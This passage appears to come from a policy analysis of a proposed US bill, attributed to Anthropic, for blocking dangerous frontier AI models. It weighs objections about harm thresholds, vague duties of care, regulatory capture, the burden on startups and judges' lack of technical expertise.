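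As Neely says, a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms acceptable. Lawsuits and other laws can still deal with those. TechSpot joked that under Anthropic's bill, $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would apparently be acceptable, but any numerical limit can be mocked this way. With a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, for example, a driver at 70 is not much safer than one at 71.

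The number also applies to future harm, so the government would not have to wait for 50 people to die. The requirement that the danger be imminent is much more likely to cause a late response. It makes sense for an emergency order that takes effect before any hearing, and Congress set a stricter test for emergency orders against banks for the same reason. A better bill would require imminent danger only for emergency orders, and not where a model is still unreleased and a judge has time to hear both sides.

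#### A duty of care may be too vague

An AI developer would have even more trouble than the railroad predicting how much care a court would demand. If the government could block a model for any lack of "reasonable" care, the developer might not learn what it had failed to do until it had already paid to train the model.

Supporters of a duty of care can answer that precise definitions are also hard to write. Khan notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, and that four years later officials still had not settled which incidents count. A duty of care would cover new dangers while officials worked out the definitions. The duty would also be fairer if the Commerce Secretary asked for a developer's evidence before training and said what was missing. Without a procedure like this, the objection is strong.

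#### Companies are writing their own test

Anthropic would have to obey the law it is drafting, so it has a reason to choose a test it can pass. This is the usual worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The bill as reported is weaker than the June framework in several ways, although Anthropic's spokesperson said that it "represents the proposals" in that framework. The bill requires imminent harm, which the framework did not, and it leaves out automated AI research as a separate ground for concern. It lets developers pay their own evaluators if the payment does not depend on the result, while the framework also suggested a common industry fund and random assignment.

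The evidence about Anthropic's motives is mixed. Its framework would tie fines to worldwide revenue and give developers no protection from lawsuits in return for compliance, and Amodei has since asked for a power to stop training runs. A company trying only to protect itself would be unlikely to propose these things. Whatever Anthropic's motives, Congress can use the company's technical knowledge and write the trigger itself. Lorica, who is generally sceptical of new AI regulation, also thinks that developers should advise regulators but not write the rules (*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, 2026).

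Companies could influence the tests even if the statute were written independently. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements of self-improving AI with AI companies. Khan warns that whoever defines such a measurement decides what counts as dangerous, even under a neutral law. She wants the methods published and checked by outsiders, with the final decision left to the public body. If private evaluators are used, ARI would route developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and bar evaluators from depending too heavily on one client.

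#### Blocking may protect the largest companies

A large developer can keep selling its old model while the government holds back the new one, but a new company may have nothing else to sell. Suppose a startup has $300 million in the bank and spends $100 million a month. A 60-day delay would use up two-thirds of its money, and investors might refuse to provide more until they knew the result. Khan calls mandatory audits and evaluations a possible "tollbooth" for startups trying to join the leading developers.

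Congress could exempt small companies, but the exemption would have to be narrow. Anthropic's framework covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. ARI's proposal would cover a company that has started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A startup with no revenue and a $300 million training budget could fall outside Anthropic's framework but not ARI's. Its model might be just as dangerous as a larger company's, so ARI's approach is safer, though it is harder on the startup.

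The government could reduce the unfairness by paying for the tests and meeting strict deadlines. It should also apply the same test to every model with similar abilities, as Anthropic's framework recommends. These measures would make a startup with a safe model less likely to go bankrupt while waiting for a decision, though they would not save a startup whose model was dangerous.

#### Judges are not AI experts

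Federal judges hear cases on many subjects, and few could tell whether a safeguard against hacking was good enough. The company would probably also have better experts than the government. An unsure judge might refuse to block the model, or might block it for months for fear of being responsible for a disaster.

Officials may not have much more expertise than judges. Khan writes that even with the roughly $100 million a year that a House draft implies, CAISI would have to compete with AI companies' salaries for very scarce staff. Lorica also expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people. Anthropic proposes sending every case to the same court in Washington, which would at least let that court's judges gain some experience. The judges could also appoint neutral experts.

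Congress could also ask judges easier questions. A judge does not need to understand how a model works to decide whether its evaluator had a conflict of interest, got only two days of access, or found that the model failed a published test. Anthropic's framework relies on questions of this kind, which is its best feature. But a judge can then protect the public only as well as the test does. If the test misses a new danger, somebody with technical knowledge has to be able to act before the test is updated, and ARI's short emergency order is the best current proposal for that.
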